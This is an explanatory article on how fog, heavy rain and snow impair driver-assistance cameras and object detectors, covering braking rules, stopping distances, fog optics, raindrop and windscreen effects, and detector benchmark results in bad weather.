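# How fog, heavy rain and snow impair car cameras and drivers at the same time

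## What does a driver-assistance camera have to detect, and how far ahead?

Driver-assistance systems use sensors to warn the driver, brake, steer or hold a speed. Many rely on a camera behind the windscreen and software that finds vehicles, people and other obstacles in its images. The most common system is automatic emergency braking (AEB), which brakes when the driver has not reacted to an imminent collision. More advanced systems steer and control speed for long stretches while the driver watches the road, and a few drive without supervision under stated conditions.

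Fog, heavy rain and snow degrade the camera's images, and the software misses objects that it would find on a clear day. The same weather impairs the driver. The driver and the system are each meant to make up for the other's mistakes, so safety depends on how often both miss the same hazard at the same time. Judging how often that happens requires knowing what the software has to find, what counts as a miss, and how early a detection must come to be useful.

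The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) made automatic emergency braking (AEB) compulsory on future cars in *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024). The rule covers two targets, a vehicle ahead in the lane and a pedestrian. In 2019, nearly 2.2 million rear-end crashes in the United States killed 1,798 people, and 6,272 pedestrians died in motor vehicle crashes. About 72% of the fatal rear-end crashes happened in clear conditions, so bad weather accounts for a minority of them, but that share does not measure how dangerous each kilometre in fog is.

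### From light to brakes

Light from a stationary car in the lane ahead passes through the windscreen and lens onto an image sensor, which produces ten or more frames a second, each a grid of numbers representing brightness. A detector, usually a neural network trained on images in which people have marked the objects, produces a list for each frame. Each entry has a box around a supposed object, a class such as "car" or "pedestrian", and a confidence score between 0 and 1. The software discards entries that score below a fixed threshold. A tracker links the remaining boxes from one frame to the next to estimate how the object is moving. The braking function then checks whether the object is in the car's path and divides its distance by the closing speed to get the time to collision. If that time is below a certain limit, the function sends a braking request.

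A miss in a single frame is usually harmless. In *The missing link*, Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021) calculated how many misses it takes to cause a crash for an automated driving system with a top speed of 40 km/h. Their detector used lidar, which measures distance by laser, but the same reasoning applies to cameras. To stop comfortably with 4 m to spare, the system had to detect a stationary car about 35 m ahead. Its tracker bridged short gaps and dropped the car only after nine consecutive missed frames. In the worst case, the vehicle was already slowing when it lost track of the car, then accelerated for 0.48 seconds from 19.65 m away, after which even emergency braking came too late. At ten frames a second, that acceleration requires five more missed frames, so a crash takes at least 14.

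In lidar scans recorded by day in clear weather, the detector missed the car ahead in about 5% of frames, or at most 6.7% after allowing for sampling error. At that upper limit, if each miss is independent of the last, the chance of 14 misses in 55 frames is about 1 in 87,000. For crowded scenes the upper limit was 11%, which raises the chance to about 1 in 490. Less than doubling the miss rate therefore made this dangerous sequence about 180 times more likely.

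That reassurance depends mostly on the assumption that errors are independent from one frame to the next. Salay and colleagues concede that a detector that misses an unusual-looking car once will probably keep missing it. They treat errors caused by precipitation as independent, which is plausible for single drops or flakes crossing the view, but fog dims the same car in every frame. The tracker also can't help with a car that emerges late from the fog, because it can only bridge gaps in the record of an object the detector has already found.

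Salvi, Trapp and Weiss (2025), in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, applied the same stopped-car case to a camera detector, using street images taken in varied weather and light. Even after they excluded two groups of conditions in which the detector was unreliable, their upper estimate for hazardous misses was 23% of frames. The two sets of recordings differ too much to compare camera with lidar, but single-frame misses by a camera are evidently not rare.

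### Hits, misses and false reports

Researchers score a detector by comparing the boxes it draws around objects with boxes drawn by people. For each pair, they divide the area the boxes share by the total area they cover, and count a match if the result exceeds a set value, often 0.5. If the detector's box is too far to one side, it counts as a false detection and the object counts as missed.

Suppose a set of images contains 100 pedestrians, and the detector reports 80 pedestrians. Of these reports, 70 match a real pedestrian and 10 mark a litter bin or a shadow. Recall is the share of the objects present that the detector finds, here 70 out of 100, or 0.70. Precision is the share of reports that are correct, here 70 out of 80, or about 0.88. The 30 pedestrians the detector misses are called false negatives.

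Both figures depend on the threshold. The numbers below are invented, but real detectors behave in the same way:

| Threshold | Pedestrians found | False reports | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 85 | 60 | 0.85 | 0.59 |
| Medium | 70 | 10 | 0.70 | 0.88 |
| High | 50 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.96 |

Plotting precision against recall for every possible threshold gives a curve, and the area under it is the average precision for that class of object. The mean over all classes is mAP (mean average precision), which ranges from 0 to 1 and is the usual measure in detector research. It is better for comparing detectors than for judging a car, because a car's detector runs at only one threshold. Salay and colleagues also object that recall and mAP count every error equally. Missing a car parked across the street lowers the score as much as missing a car in the lane, though only the second error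 can cause a crash in that lane.

### Why a braking system accepts misses

The right threshold depends on how much harm each kind of error does. A false report can make an AEB system brake hard on an open road with traffic close behind. At ten frames a second, a detector processes 36,000 frames an hour, so one false report in every 10,000 frames would mean three or four an hour, much more often than real emergencies occur.

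The original text of the United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 152* (2020), which sets the conditions for approving AEB in many countries outside the United States, also states that false warnings and false braking should not be so frequent that drivers switch the system off. Carmakers have also had to recall vehicles over unexpected braking, according to a second NHTSA document of November 2024 with the same title as the agency's rule. Land Line's *NHTSA: Automatic emergency braking 'has not progressed' as expected* reports that truck drivers have complained of braking set off by the shadow of an overpass.

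Two recent prototypes show the trade-off between missing threats and braking unnecessarily. *GatedVLA with Camera-Based Emergency Braking* (2026), a report on an entry to a simulated driving contest, describes an early setting that triggered braking at least one second before impact in 38 of 41 front collisions. The same setting also braked in 29 of 46 runs that needed no braking, mostly because of cars parked at the kerb. When the system viewed these cars at an angle, the corners of their bounding boxes reached into the planned path. In *Radar Guided Camera Verification for Automatic Emergency Braking* (2026), the system missed none of 33 staged threats but braked in all three sessions without a threat.

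*Corridor-Based Monitoring and Emergency Braking Decision for Automated Vehicle Safety* (2026) describes the opposite approach, a last-resort brake that waits for several urgent frames in a row. In simulated crossing conflicts, it braked needlessly in only 1.1% of harmless runs, but it braked in only about 76% of avoidable collisions (26,276 of 34,663). These figures cannot rank the systems, because the sensors and scenarios differ and three harmless sessions are very few. The results do show the same trade-off between avoiding needless braking and braking when a collision can be avoided.

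US carmakers and the regulator, NHTSA, disagree about how strict the trade-off between missed detections and false alarms is. The carmakers argued that requiring cars to avoid all contact in tests at up to 100 km/h would force earlier braking and therefore cause more false alarms. NHTSA reasonably called this largely speculative, since the carmakers offered no data on how much false braking would increase, but the agency had no data either. A better detector can improve both precision and recall, and systems were improving. Between model years 2023 and 2024, the share of tested vehicles that avoided a stationary car at 70 km/h in every run rose from 10% to 56%. For any given detector, however, adjusting the threshold to reduce one type of error still increases the other.

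If rain lowers the detector's confidence score for a real pedestrian from 0.7 to 0.4, a system with a threshold of 0.5 discards the detection and does not pass it to the braking function.

### Who backs up whom

How much a missed object matters depends on who else could notice it. With automatic emergency braking (AEB), the driver drives and the system acts as a backup, braking if the driver has not or adding force if the driver brakes too weakly. SAE's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the engineering standard that defines the "levels" of automation, does not class AEB as driving automation because it intervenes only for a moment and leaves the driver's role unchanged. If the detector misses a stopped car, an attentive driver is no worse off than in a car without AEB, but an inattentive driver has no backup.

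In partial automation (SAE Level 2), the system steers and controls speed continuously, and the driver is the backup. According to PAVE's *SAE Levels* (2026), a handout for the public, people using such features are still driving, even with their feet off the pedals, and must supervise constantly. If the system misses the stopped car, it may continue towards it at the set speed until the driver intervenes. The SAE definitions assign the driver's role according to the system's design, so a driver who stops watching the road still counts as the backup.

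An automated driving system (SAE Level 3 and above) has no supervising driver. Under NHTSA's *Levels of Automation*, a Level 3 system needs a person available to take over on request, while a Level 4 system needs no driver within its limited service area. The system can request a takeover only for a problem it has detected, so these requests offer little protection against objects it misses. Safety therefore depends heavily on the weather in which the manufacturer allows the system to operate, which is part of its operational design domain.

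Automatic emergency braking (AEB) usually remains active while partial automation is steering. If both rely on the same camera and it misses an object, both can fail to respond.

### How far ahead is early enough

A detection helps only if the car can still stop. The distance it needs is

d = v·t + v²/(2a),

where v is the speed in metres per second, t the reaction time and a the deceleration. The first term is the distance the car covers before the brakes take hold, and the second is the braking distance itself. At 100 km/h, or 27.8 m/s, a driver who reacts in 1.5 seconds covers about 42 m before braking. With good brakes on a dry road (7 m/s²) another 55 m follow, and on a wet road (5 m/s²) another 77 m.

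A machine reacts faster. If it needs half a second to confirm the object over several frames and build up brake pressure, the totals at 100 km/h are:

| Road | Driver, 1.5 s | Machine, 0.5 s |
|---|---|---|
| Dry, 7 m/s² | 97 m | 69 m |
| Wet, 5 m/s² | 119 m | 91 m |

The machine's quicker reaction saves 28 m but does not change the braking distance. A wet road cancels most of that saving, so the machine needs only 6 m less to stop in the wet than the driver needs in the dry. Speed makes a larger difference, because braking distance grows with the square of speed. At 50 km/h on the same wet road, the driver needs about 40 m to stop.

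AEB brakes later than it could, for two reasons. Under the original text of UN Regulation No. 152, a warning should come at least 0.8 seconds before braking for a car ahead, where the system can anticipate the collision that early, which gives the driver time to act first. Braking early also requires predicting what other road users will do. To stop from 100 km/h at 7 m/s², a car must start braking two seconds before it would otherwise reach the obstacle, compared with 0.8 seconds at 40 km/h. In two seconds, a pedestrian walking at 5 km/h covers almost 3 m, enough to step into the car's path or out of it.

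Regulators' braking rules imply very different detection distances. The 2020 UN text required an approved car to avoid hitting a stationary car at up to 40 km/h on a dry road in good light, but allowed a car travelling at 60 km/h to hit it at 35 km/h. The US rule requires cars to avoid any contact in tests at up to 100 km/h, which the carmakers' association calls unrealistic, according to a Reuters report in Boursorama's *Les États-Unis proposent d'accorder aux constructeurs automobiles jusqu'en 2031*. In November 2026 NHTSA proposed postponing the deadline for large manufacturers from 2029 to 2031. CollisionWeek's *NHTSA Proposes Two-Year Extension of Automatic Emergency Braking Deadline* (2026) reported that the agency cited tests in which 2025 models struggled at high speed and in low light.

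Distant objects are hard to detect partly because they look small. For a camera 1,920 pixels wide with a 50-degree field of view, a car 1.8 m wide spans about 37 pixels at 100 m, and a pedestrian 0.5 m wide spans about 10. Fog also reduces the contrast of those pixels.

Late detection still has some value. If a driver on the wet road starts to react only 80 m from the stopped car, the impact comes at about 71 km/h instead of 100, which may decide whether the people inside survive. But a detection inside the stopping distance comes too late to avoid the crash, and recall calculated without regard to distance still includes it as a success. A detector that finds 90 of 100 pedestrians, but only at 60 m, is of no use for stopping in time from 100 km/h.

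## What do fog, rain and snow do to the camera's image?

A pedestrian 100 m away fills only a few pixels, and these help the detector only if they differ in brightness from the pixels around them. Fog, rain and snow can reduce that difference, hide it, or add unrelated differences in brightness. They do this in the air, on the glass in front of the lens and on the road.

How fog, rain and snow in the air affect the image depends heavily on particle size. Garg and Nayar, in *Photometric Model of a Rain Drop*, put fog droplets at 1 to 10 micrometres (thousandths of a millimetre), too small for a camera to show individually. Each pixel records the combined effect of very many droplets, so a short formula describes fog well. Raindrops and snowflakes are large enough to show up one by one, and they move, so the image changes from frame to frame.

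### Fog: the standard model

Divide the fog between a car and the camera into thin slices. Each slice scatters a fixed fraction of the car's light out of the camera's line of sight. If that fraction is β per metre, a slice of thickness dx removes βI·dx from a brightness of I. The slice also catches daylight from all around and scatters some of it towards the camera, which adds βA·dx. Here A is the brightness of fog so deep that nothing behind it shows. The two effects together give

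dI/dx = −βI + βA = −β(I − A).

So the brightness drifts towards A, and the gap between them shrinks by the same fraction with every metre. If J is the brightness the car would have in clear air, the camera at distance d receives

I = J·t + A(1 − t), with t = e^(−βd).

The first term is the car's own light, and t is the share of it that gets through. The second term is airlight, the daylight that the fog scatters into the lens. As an object gets farther away, t falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0, and the object's brightness changes from its own to the grey of the fog. A black car therefore looks paler the farther away it is.

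If a car has only fog behind it, the background has brightness A. Subtracting A from both sides of the formula gives I − A = (J − A)·t. Dividing by A turns both differences into contrasts with the background, so the contrast in fog is the clear-air contrast multiplied by t = e^(−βd).

The visibility range V is the distance at which 5% of the contrast is left. Setting e^(−βV) = 0.05 gives V = 2.996/β, or roughly 3/β. Meteorologists speak of fog when visibility drops below 1 km, as *A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection* (2026) notes, which corresponds to a β of at least 0.003 per metre. Roads see much thicker fog than that. The simulated driving scenes in *FogDrive* (2026) come in three densities, and the formula gives the contrast left in each:

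| Distance to the object | Visibility 50 m (β = 0.06) | Visibility 100 m (β = 0.03) | Visibility 165 m (β = 0.018) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 m | 22% | 47% | 64% |
| 50 m | 5% | 22% | 41% |
| 100 m | 0.2% | 5% | 17% |

In the middle column, contrast halves with every 23 m of fog. An automatic system needs about 91 m to stop from 100 km/h on a wet road. At that distance, 6.5% of the contrast remains, compared with 0.4% in fog with 50 m visibility.

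These percentages are also for a favourable case, a car seen against nothing but fog. A pedestrian usually appears against a road or a hedge, and airlight brightens that background too. Suppose that, on a scale from 0 to 255, a dark coat has a brightness of 40, the road right behind it 80 and the fog 200. In clear air the coat is half as bright as the road, a contrast of 50%. At 50 m, in fog with 100 m visibility, the difference shrinks from 40 to 9 while the road brightens from 80 to 173. The contrast falls to about 5%, which is a tenth of its clear-air value rather than the 22% expected from the table. Lit tail lamps remain much easier to see than paintwork or clothing because they start out far brighter than the fog.

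The formula has limits. For *Estimating Fog Parameters from a Sequence of Stereo Images*, Ding, Mota and colleagues (2025) recorded more than 40 minutes of driving in real fog. They found that β has to vary along the route because fog is patchy, so they treat it as constant only over the short stretch of road around the car. They also point out that cameras adjust tones before saving an image, so pixel values are not proportional to light. Most studies use pixel values in the formula anyway, which biases their estimates of β. The formula also applies only to fog, mist and haze by day. It fails for rain and snow because their particles are too unevenly spread.

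Lee and Shang (2016) raise a more basic objection in *Visibility*. The rule that visibility is inversely proportional to β goes back a century to the meteorologist Koschmieder, and by their analysis it works only where an object of ordinary size is visible from tens of kilometres away, which is not the case in fog. Whether or not they are right, "100 m visibility" is best read here as a label for a β of 0.03 per metre, not as the distance at which a camera loses sight of a car.

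### Why software cannot bring a distant object back

If software can estimate A and t, it can subtract the airlight from every pixel and divide the rest by t to recover J. Dehazing software does something like this, and the results can be striking on moderately hazy photographs. At the edge of the visibility range, though, t is 0.05, so the division multiplies everything that remains, including errors, by 20.

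Some of those errors come from light itself, which arrives as separate photons. Even under steady lighting, the number that reaches a pixel varies at random from one exposure to the next, and this variation grows with the amount of light. Treibitz and Schechner, in *Recovery Limits in Pointwise Degradation*, therefore distinguish two kinds of damage from airlight. It lowers contrast, which software can largely reverse by subtraction, but it also adds random variation that subtraction doesn't remove. The sensor's electronics add further noise.

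Treibitz and Schechner calibrated an older digital still camera, the Nikon D100, and derived a formula for each pixel's signal-to-noise ratio. They applied it to an object that differs from its background by a quarter of the camera's brightness range. At the camera's more light-sensitive setting (ISO 800), the formula gives a ratio of about 7 in clear air. In fog with 100 m visibility, it gives 2.7 at 25 m, 1.2 at 50 m and 0.25 at 100 m. Stretching the contrast raises signal and noise by the same factor, so the ratio at 100 m stays at 0.25.

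Averaging neighbouring pixels improves the ratio. The mean of a square 12 pixels wide has one twelfth of the noise of a single pixel, but averaging also erases any detail smaller than the square. Noise therefore limits how small an object software can recover. At 100 m in this fog, again at ISO 800, an object has to be about 12 pixels across to be recovered 95% of the time. With the car camera described earlier, a car at that distance is 37 pixels wide, which is enough, but a pedestrian is 10 pixels wide, slightly below the minimum. A filter shaped like a standing person could also use the pedestrian's 35 pixels of height.

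The minimum depends on the object's contrast and the camera's settings. If the object differs from its background by only a tenth of the brightness range, as houses in front of trees did in the paper's photographs, the minimum rises to 31 pixels. At the less sensitive setting (ISO 200), which needs more light but produces less noise, the two minimums drop to about 4 and 9 pixels. A modern car camera will have other values, but in any camera small, low-contrast objects in poor light disappear first.

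Treibitz and Schechner also photographed a village 18 km away through haze that let through about 5% of the light, as at the edge of the visibility range. With a 300 mm lens, contrast stretching brought out individual houses about 10 m wide. With a 90 mm lens on the same camera moments later, the houses merged. The 90 mm lens could in principle resolve 1.6 m at that distance, so each house still covered several pixels, but too few to average out the noise. Car cameras need a wide view of the road, so they are closer to the 90 mm case.

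The camera also loses detail because it records only a limited number of brightness steps, 256 in an image with 8 bits per pixel. If two surfaces differ by 15 steps in clear air and fog removes 95% of that difference, less than one step remains, and the camera may store the same number for both. According to *Harnessing Optical Imaging Limit Through Atmospheric Scattering Media* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2024), the contrast that reaches the sensor has to exceed both about three times the noise and the smallest difference the camera can record.

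They tested the condition in a fog chamber, with a black-and-white test chart 16 m from the cameras. The 8-bit camera was limited by its brightness steps, and the 16-bit camera by noise. Two common dehazing methods let observers read the 8-bit images through about 12% more fog, or less when the details were small. Outdoors, with the chart 5 km away, averaging 200 frames extended the 16-bit camera's range by a factor of 1.2. Recording those frames took 20 seconds. A car at 100 km/h travels more than 500 m in that time, so its camera could average only a few frames before the scene changed.

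Treibitz and Schechner derived their limit for simple averaging filters, so it does not cover neural networks. They expect, but have not verified, that more elaborate processing would not do much better. A detector trained to recognize objects such as pedestrians can combine faint evidence from a whole outline, so it may find some that a person would miss in a contrast-stretched image. But it works from the same pixel values, so training cannot restore a difference that the camera did not record.

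### Headlights in fog

At night, street lamps, other vehicles and above all the car's own headlights replace the sky as the source of airlight, so A varies across the image. For this reason, *Semantic Foggy Scene Understanding with Synthetic Data* (2017) points to separate models for night-time haze.

Headlights most strongly light the fog just in front of the bumper, and light scattered back from there has the shortest distance to travel to the camera. This creates a bright veil between the camera and everything farther away. Main beam can make the image worse because it points higher and lights more of the fog in the camera's line of sight.

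At night, an unlit pedestrian is also dimmer than the daytime formula suggests. The headlight beam has to cross the fog twice, out and back, so the share of light that survives is e^(−2βd). With 100 m visibility and a pedestrian 50 m away, that is 5%, compared with 22% by day. The beam also spreads out with distance, which weakens it even on clear nights. Lidar has the same problem because it also supplies its own light. In the densest *FogDrive* scenes, the lidar data include reflections from fog close to the sensor, and the lidar's usable range drops sharply.

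### Raindrops in the air

A falling raindrop is transparent but rarely looks like the scene behind it. Garg and Nayar showed that a drop acts as a wide-angle lens, bending light from almost half of the surroundings towards the camera. They checked their equations with a clear acrylic ball in front of a light box, and the predicted brightness was off by about 3 steps out of 256. When they filmed drops falling in front of stripes in different shades of grey, a drop's average brightness depended little on the stripe behind it, because the background fills only a small part of the drop's field of view. Outdoors, much of the rest is sky, so a drop tends to be bright and stands out most against something dark, such as a tyre, a black car or a dark coat.

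A raindrop falls while the shutter is open, so the camera records it as a streak. A drop 2 mm across falls at 6 to 7 m/s and covers about 5 cm in an 8-millisecond exposure, which makes the streak about 25 times as long as the drop is wide. From a moving car, the streaks are longer and slant outwards from the centre of the image because the car is driving into the rain.

A longer exposure makes rain streaks less visible. Each drop spends a smaller part of the exposure in front of any given pixel, so its mark weakens in proportion to 1/T, where T is the exposure time. More drops cross the pixel, in proportion to T, but because they arrive at random, their number fluctuates only in proportion to √T. Multiplying the strength of each mark by this fluctuation gives a disturbance that falls as 1/√T. Measurements on a Columbia University web page about this research agree with that rule for exposures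 from 8 to 125 milliseconds, over which rain becomes about four times less visible.

According to *When Does a Camera See Rain?*, choosing a suitable exposure and depth of field can reduce the effects of rain or even remove them without altering the scene. This works for a camera watching a quiet street, but much of the rain remains in a car camera's images. For traffic, Garg and Nayar's patent *Systems and Methods for Reducing Rain Effects in Images* (2010) calls for an exposure of about 8 milliseconds, because longer ones smear moving vehicles. For people walking on a pavement, it allows 66 milliseconds, during which a car at 100 km/h would travel 1.8 m. The patent also lists scenes in which no combination of settings helps without spoiling the picture.

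Heavier rain brings larger drops as well as more of them. For *The Effect of Rainfall and Illumination on Automotive Sensors Detection Performance*, Li, Bamminger and colleagues (2023) tested sensors in artificial rain of 25 and 100 mm per hour. They class these rates as moderate and heavy, although many weather services would already call 25 mm per hour heavy. According to a standard formula for raindrop sizes, which Garg and Nayar also use, the air at the higher rate holds 1.7 times as many drops of 1 mm diameter as at the lower rate, but nearly five times as many of 3 mm. Since a drop's visibility grows with the square of its size, according to Garg and Nayar, the few large drops cause much of the disturbance.

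Only rain close to the camera produces separate streaks. For the car camera in the earlier example, a drop 2 mm across is narrower than a pixel beyond about 4 m. Farther away, the drops blend into a thin veil that acts much like fog, so rain both dims the scene and streaks it, as *Physics Based Rendering for Improving Robustness to Rain* (2019) describes. The veil is weak. Based on the light intercepted by the drops in the standard formula, visibility is very roughly 1 km at 25 mm of rain per hour and half a kilometre at 100 mm per hour. Even then, more than half of the contrast would remain at a distance of 100 m. So when a camera's image is poor in ordinary rain, water on the windscreen and spray from other vehicles are more likely causes than the rain in the air.

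### Drops and film on the glass

A small drop on the windscreen can completely hide a car 100 m away, along with the lane on either side, because the drop is so close to the lens. If the glass is 5 cm from the lens, a drop 4 mm across is about 165 pixels wide in the example camera's image, while the car is 37 pixels wide.

How a drop on the glass affects the image depends on its size relative to the lens opening. The camera focuses on the road, so the drop is far out of focus and appears as a soft patch with no clear edge. Light that enters the lens beside the drop still forms a sharp image, while light that passes through the drop bends and lands elsewhere on the sensor. A drop much smaller than the lens opening therefore only lowers the contrast of the scene behind it, while one larger than the opening replaces that part of the scene with a smear of sky and road.

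Water that spreads into an uneven film blurs the whole picture, because its ripples bend the light by varying amounts. Dirt and dried road salt behave more like fog. Treibitz and Schechner describe a dirty window with an equation of the same form, in which the dirt blocks part of the light and scatters other light into the camera. Unlike in fog, the effect varies across the glass and the loss doesn't depend on how far away the object is, so dirt affects a pedestrian at 10 m as much as one at 100 m. The effect is worst with a low sun or oncoming headlights, when the dirt has the most light to scatter.

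Driving fast puts more water on the glass. When drops fall at 6 or 7 m/s, an upright surface on a car travelling at almost 28 m/s collects around four times as much rain as a stationary horizontal surface of the same size. A sloping windscreen collects somewhat less, partly because the air flowing over the car carries small drops away.

Wipers deal with most of this when the camera looks through the part of the windscreen they sweep. A blade blocks the view for perhaps one or two frames, which a tracker can usually bridge. New drops that collect between sweeps and worn blades that leave a film cause more trouble. Li and colleagues cite earlier work in which wipers kept the glass clear, but heavier rain still shortened the distance the camera could see until assistance functions switched off. Cameras mounted outside, for instance under a mirror or on the tailgate, usually have no wiper, so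 a drop can sit on the lens until it dries or the wind moves it.

### Spray and the wet road

On a wet road, tyres throw up water, and the air behind the vehicle breaks much of it into fine droplets. Close to the tyres, this spray resembles dense fog mixed with large, dirty drops. Unlike natural fog, it is concentrated behind the moving vehicle, where a following car's camera needs a clear view to detect that vehicle and whatever is in front of it.

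The fog formula still applies if β takes a high value inside the cloud and a value near zero elsewhere. For example, a cloud 10 m deep with an illustrative β of 0.1 per metre lets through only 37% of the light, whether the object behind it is 20 m or 80 m away. Dropping back therefore helps little while the cloud stays between the camera and the vehicle ahead, although less dirty water lands on the windscreen. The cloud's density also changes with puddles, wind and speed, so an object can fade and reappear within seconds. Behind a lorry, the cloud may last for as long as the car follows.

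Water also changes how the road surface looks. Dry asphalt is rough and scatters light in all directions, so it appears evenly grey. Water fills the hollows and turns the surface into a dark, imperfect mirror. By day it reflects bright sky, and the glare can be as bright as a painted lane marking. At night it reflects the headlamps and tail lamps of other vehicles as long streaks below the real ones. These reflections move with the vehicles, so a tracker cannot filter them out as random noise. Some camera systems judge distance from the point where a vehicle meets the road, and a reflection can blur that point even if the software detects the vehicle. These effects last until the road dries, even after the rain stops.

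### Snow in the air and on the camera

Snowflakes are white and opaque, and can be several times larger than raindrops. They fall at about 1 m/s, so a stationary camera records them as compact spots, whereas raindrops leave streaks. A clump of snow 1 cm across and 2 m from the example camera appears about 10 pixels wide, the same as a pedestrian at 100 m.

For *Analysis of LiDAR and Camera Data in Real-World Weather Conditions*, Goberville, El-Yabroudi and colleagues (2020) put a camera on a cart outdoors in Michigan and ran Nvidia's object-recognition software on images taken in fair, cloudy and rainy weather and in light snow. In one image, the software labelled a single snowflake as a road sign. Wrong labels were most frequent in light snow and least frequent in fair weather. The test is weak evidence of how often a car would make such mistakes, because the targets were less than 5 m from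 the camera and the site was not a road, which led to errors even in fair weather.

Snowflakes also disturb software that tracks small details from frame to frame. *Analysis of Rain and Snow in Frequency Space* attributes this to brightness changes that look chaotic at any one point. Across the whole image, however, the changes follow a pattern that a model can predict, so software has some chance of separating falling snow from the scene. At night, headlights turn each nearby flake into a bright moving spot. Heavy snowfall also veils the scene as fog does.

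Snow on the camera window impairs the image for longer than snow in the air. A thin, wet layer scatters light, as dirt does, while a thicker layer blocks the view. Ice can block it for the rest of the journey. Wipers remove loose snow but slide over ice that has bonded to the glass. A heater melts the ice, given enough time and power, but the meltwater can refreeze into a rim at the edge of the heated area. The wheels also throw slush onto outside cameras, and the salt remains after the water evaporates. In cold weather, moisture can condense on the inside of the windscreen in front of the lens, where the wipers can't reach.

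### A white road and the camera's exposure

The software finds a lane by looking for the sharp change in brightness between the paint and the asphalt. Snow lying on the road covers both, so the camera may record no markings even through a clean window and clear air. The tyres of earlier vehicles then expose dark tracks with sharp edges. These tracks may roughly follow the lane or cut across it at a bend, and software that looks for long parallel edges can mistake them for lane boundaries. Snow also covers kerbs, changes the outlines of parked cars and buries the lower part of signs. Even in a clear image, the scene therefore differs from those on which the detector was trained, a difference engineers call domain shift.

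Snow can make some people and objects easier to detect. A person in dark clothes contrasts more with snow than with wet asphalt, though a white car or a person in a pale coat contrasts less.

Bright snow also affects the camera's exposure. Automatic exposure typically aims for a medium brightness across the image, so when snow doubles the average light in the scene, the camera halves the exposure and everything else comes out darker. If the folds and edges of a dark coat spanned 40 brightness steps before, they now span 20, while the sensor's own noise stays the same. If the camera instead exposes for the coat, the snow reaches the top of the brightness scale, where all differences disappear, and a white car loses its outline. Sensors with a wide brightness range reduce this problem, as do cameras that combine a short and a long exposure, but combining exposures can leave double edges on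 moving objects. Shorter exposures probably also make falling flakes more noticeable, if snow follows the same rule as rain.

The table lists the effects by where they arise. Wipers and heaters clear only the glass, so a camera's visual range can still be too short when its window is clean.

| Effect | Where it arises | How long it lasts | Does wiping or heating remove it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fog veil | Air | Minutes to hours, often in patches | No |
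| Headlight backscatter | Air | While the lights shine into fog or snow | No, though dipping the beam reduces it |
| Rain streaks and falling flakes | Air | One or a few frames each, throughout the shower | No |
| Spray | Air | Seconds, or as long as the car follows another vehicle | Wiping clears only what lands on the glass |
| Drops and water film | Glass | Until the next wiper pass, longer on outside cameras | Wiping does, until more water lands |
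| Dirt and salt | Glass | Until someone or something washes it off | Wiping with washer fluid does |
| Condensation inside the windscreen | Glass | Minutes | Heating or dry air does |
| Snow and ice on the window | Glass | Minutes to the whole journey | Wiping removes loose snow, heating melts ice |
| Reflections on wet asphalt | Road | Until the road dries | No |
| Covered markings and changed backgrounds | Road | Hours to weeks, until ploughing or thaw | No |
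| Exposure errors from bright snow | Road and surroundings | While snow fills much of the image | No |

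## How many objects does a detector miss in bad weather?

On clear days, the research detector YOLO11m misses about 45% of the pedestrians in street images, many of them probably small, distant or partly hidden. In a 2026 test on real images, rain raised that share to 58%. In tests with fog, detectors have missed anywhere from almost no extra objects to most objects, depending on how thick the fog is, how far away the objects are and which images the detector was trained on.

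### From a faint image to a missing box

A detector's first layers respond to local differences in brightness, mainly edges. Later layers combine edges into parts such as wheels or legs, and parts into whole objects. In fog with a visibility range of 100 m, a car 50 m away keeps 22% of its contrast, so its edges weaken in proportion while the sensor noise stays the same. The network often still draws a box around the car, but with a lower score, and the detector discards the box if the score falls below a threshold.

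Detectors tend to miss distant objects first. Most detectors shrink the image before processing it to save computing time. In an image shrunk to 768 pixels wide, the example camera's pedestrian at 100 m goes from 10 pixels wide to 4, and the car from 37 to 15. YOLO detectors typically divide the image into cells at least 8 pixels wide, so the pedestrian is at most half as wide as a cell. Strong contrast can make up for small size on a clear day, but distant objects lose that contrast in fog.

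A detector can also miss an object that is visible enough in the image. A detector trained on clear images learns that cars have crisp outlines, a dark shadow underneath and dry asphalt around them. A pale silhouette in fog, or a car above its own reflection on a wet road, fits that pattern poorly. This effect is due to domain shift. Retraining on foggy images can show how large it is, because any object a fog-trained detector finds must still be present in the pixels. In the simulated scenes of *FogDrive*, training on fog removed nearly all of the drop in detection at visibility ranges of 165 m and 100 m, but not at 50 m.

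A tracker offers little help in fog, because a distant car stays faint from frame to frame and the misses come in long runs.

### Five detectors in real fog, rain and snow

Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026), in *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, trained five detectors only on clear daytime images. The 12,424 training images came from BDD100K, a large collection of dashcam video from the University of California, Berkeley. They tested the detectors on another 3,563 clear images from BDD100K as a baseline, and on ACDC (Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool, 2021), a set of Swiss street scenes in fog, rain, snow and darkness.

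The detectors represent three designs. The YOLO models process the whole image in one pass. Faster R-CNN first proposes regions that might contain an object and then classifies each one. DETR uses a transformer, a type of network that relates every part of the image to every other part. All five had to find cars, buses, trucks and people. The table gives each detector's mAP in clear weather and the percentage by which it fell in each condition:

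| Detector | Clear mAP | Fog | Rain | Snow | Night |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8n (small) | 0.60 | 0% | 29% | 24% | 58% |
| YOLOv8m (medium) | 0.67 | 0% | 25% | 23% | 53% |
| YOLO11m (medium) | 0.68 | 0% | 24% | 24% | 54% |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.56 | 0% | 19% | 16% | 50% |
| DETR | 0.28 | 3% | 35% | 24% | 63% |

Darkness impaired detection far more than any daytime weather did. Sakaridis and colleagues recorded each condition separately, so no test image combines fog with rain, or bad weather with darkness. Rain at night probably impairs detection more than rain or darkness alone, but the test did not measure how much more.

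Faster R-CNN lost the smallest share of its score in rain and snow, and Mahin and colleagues rank it as the most robust of the five detectors. But its clear-weather score was lower than YOLO11m's, and in rain it scored 0.45 compared with 0.52 for YOLO11m, so a car with YOLO11m would have the better detector despite the larger drop. DETR's clear-weather score is so low that the shared training settings probably didn't suit it, which makes its losses weak evidence about transformers in general. Mahin and colleagues also used a single fixed random seed, so differences of a few percentage points between detectors may be due to chance.

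For safety, the share of objects missed matters more than mAP. These are the shares for YOLO11m, the detector with the highest clear-weather score:

| Object | Clear | Fog | Rain | Snow | Night |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cars | 24% | 24% | 26% | 23% | 40% |
| People | 45% | 55% | 58% | 53% | 64% |
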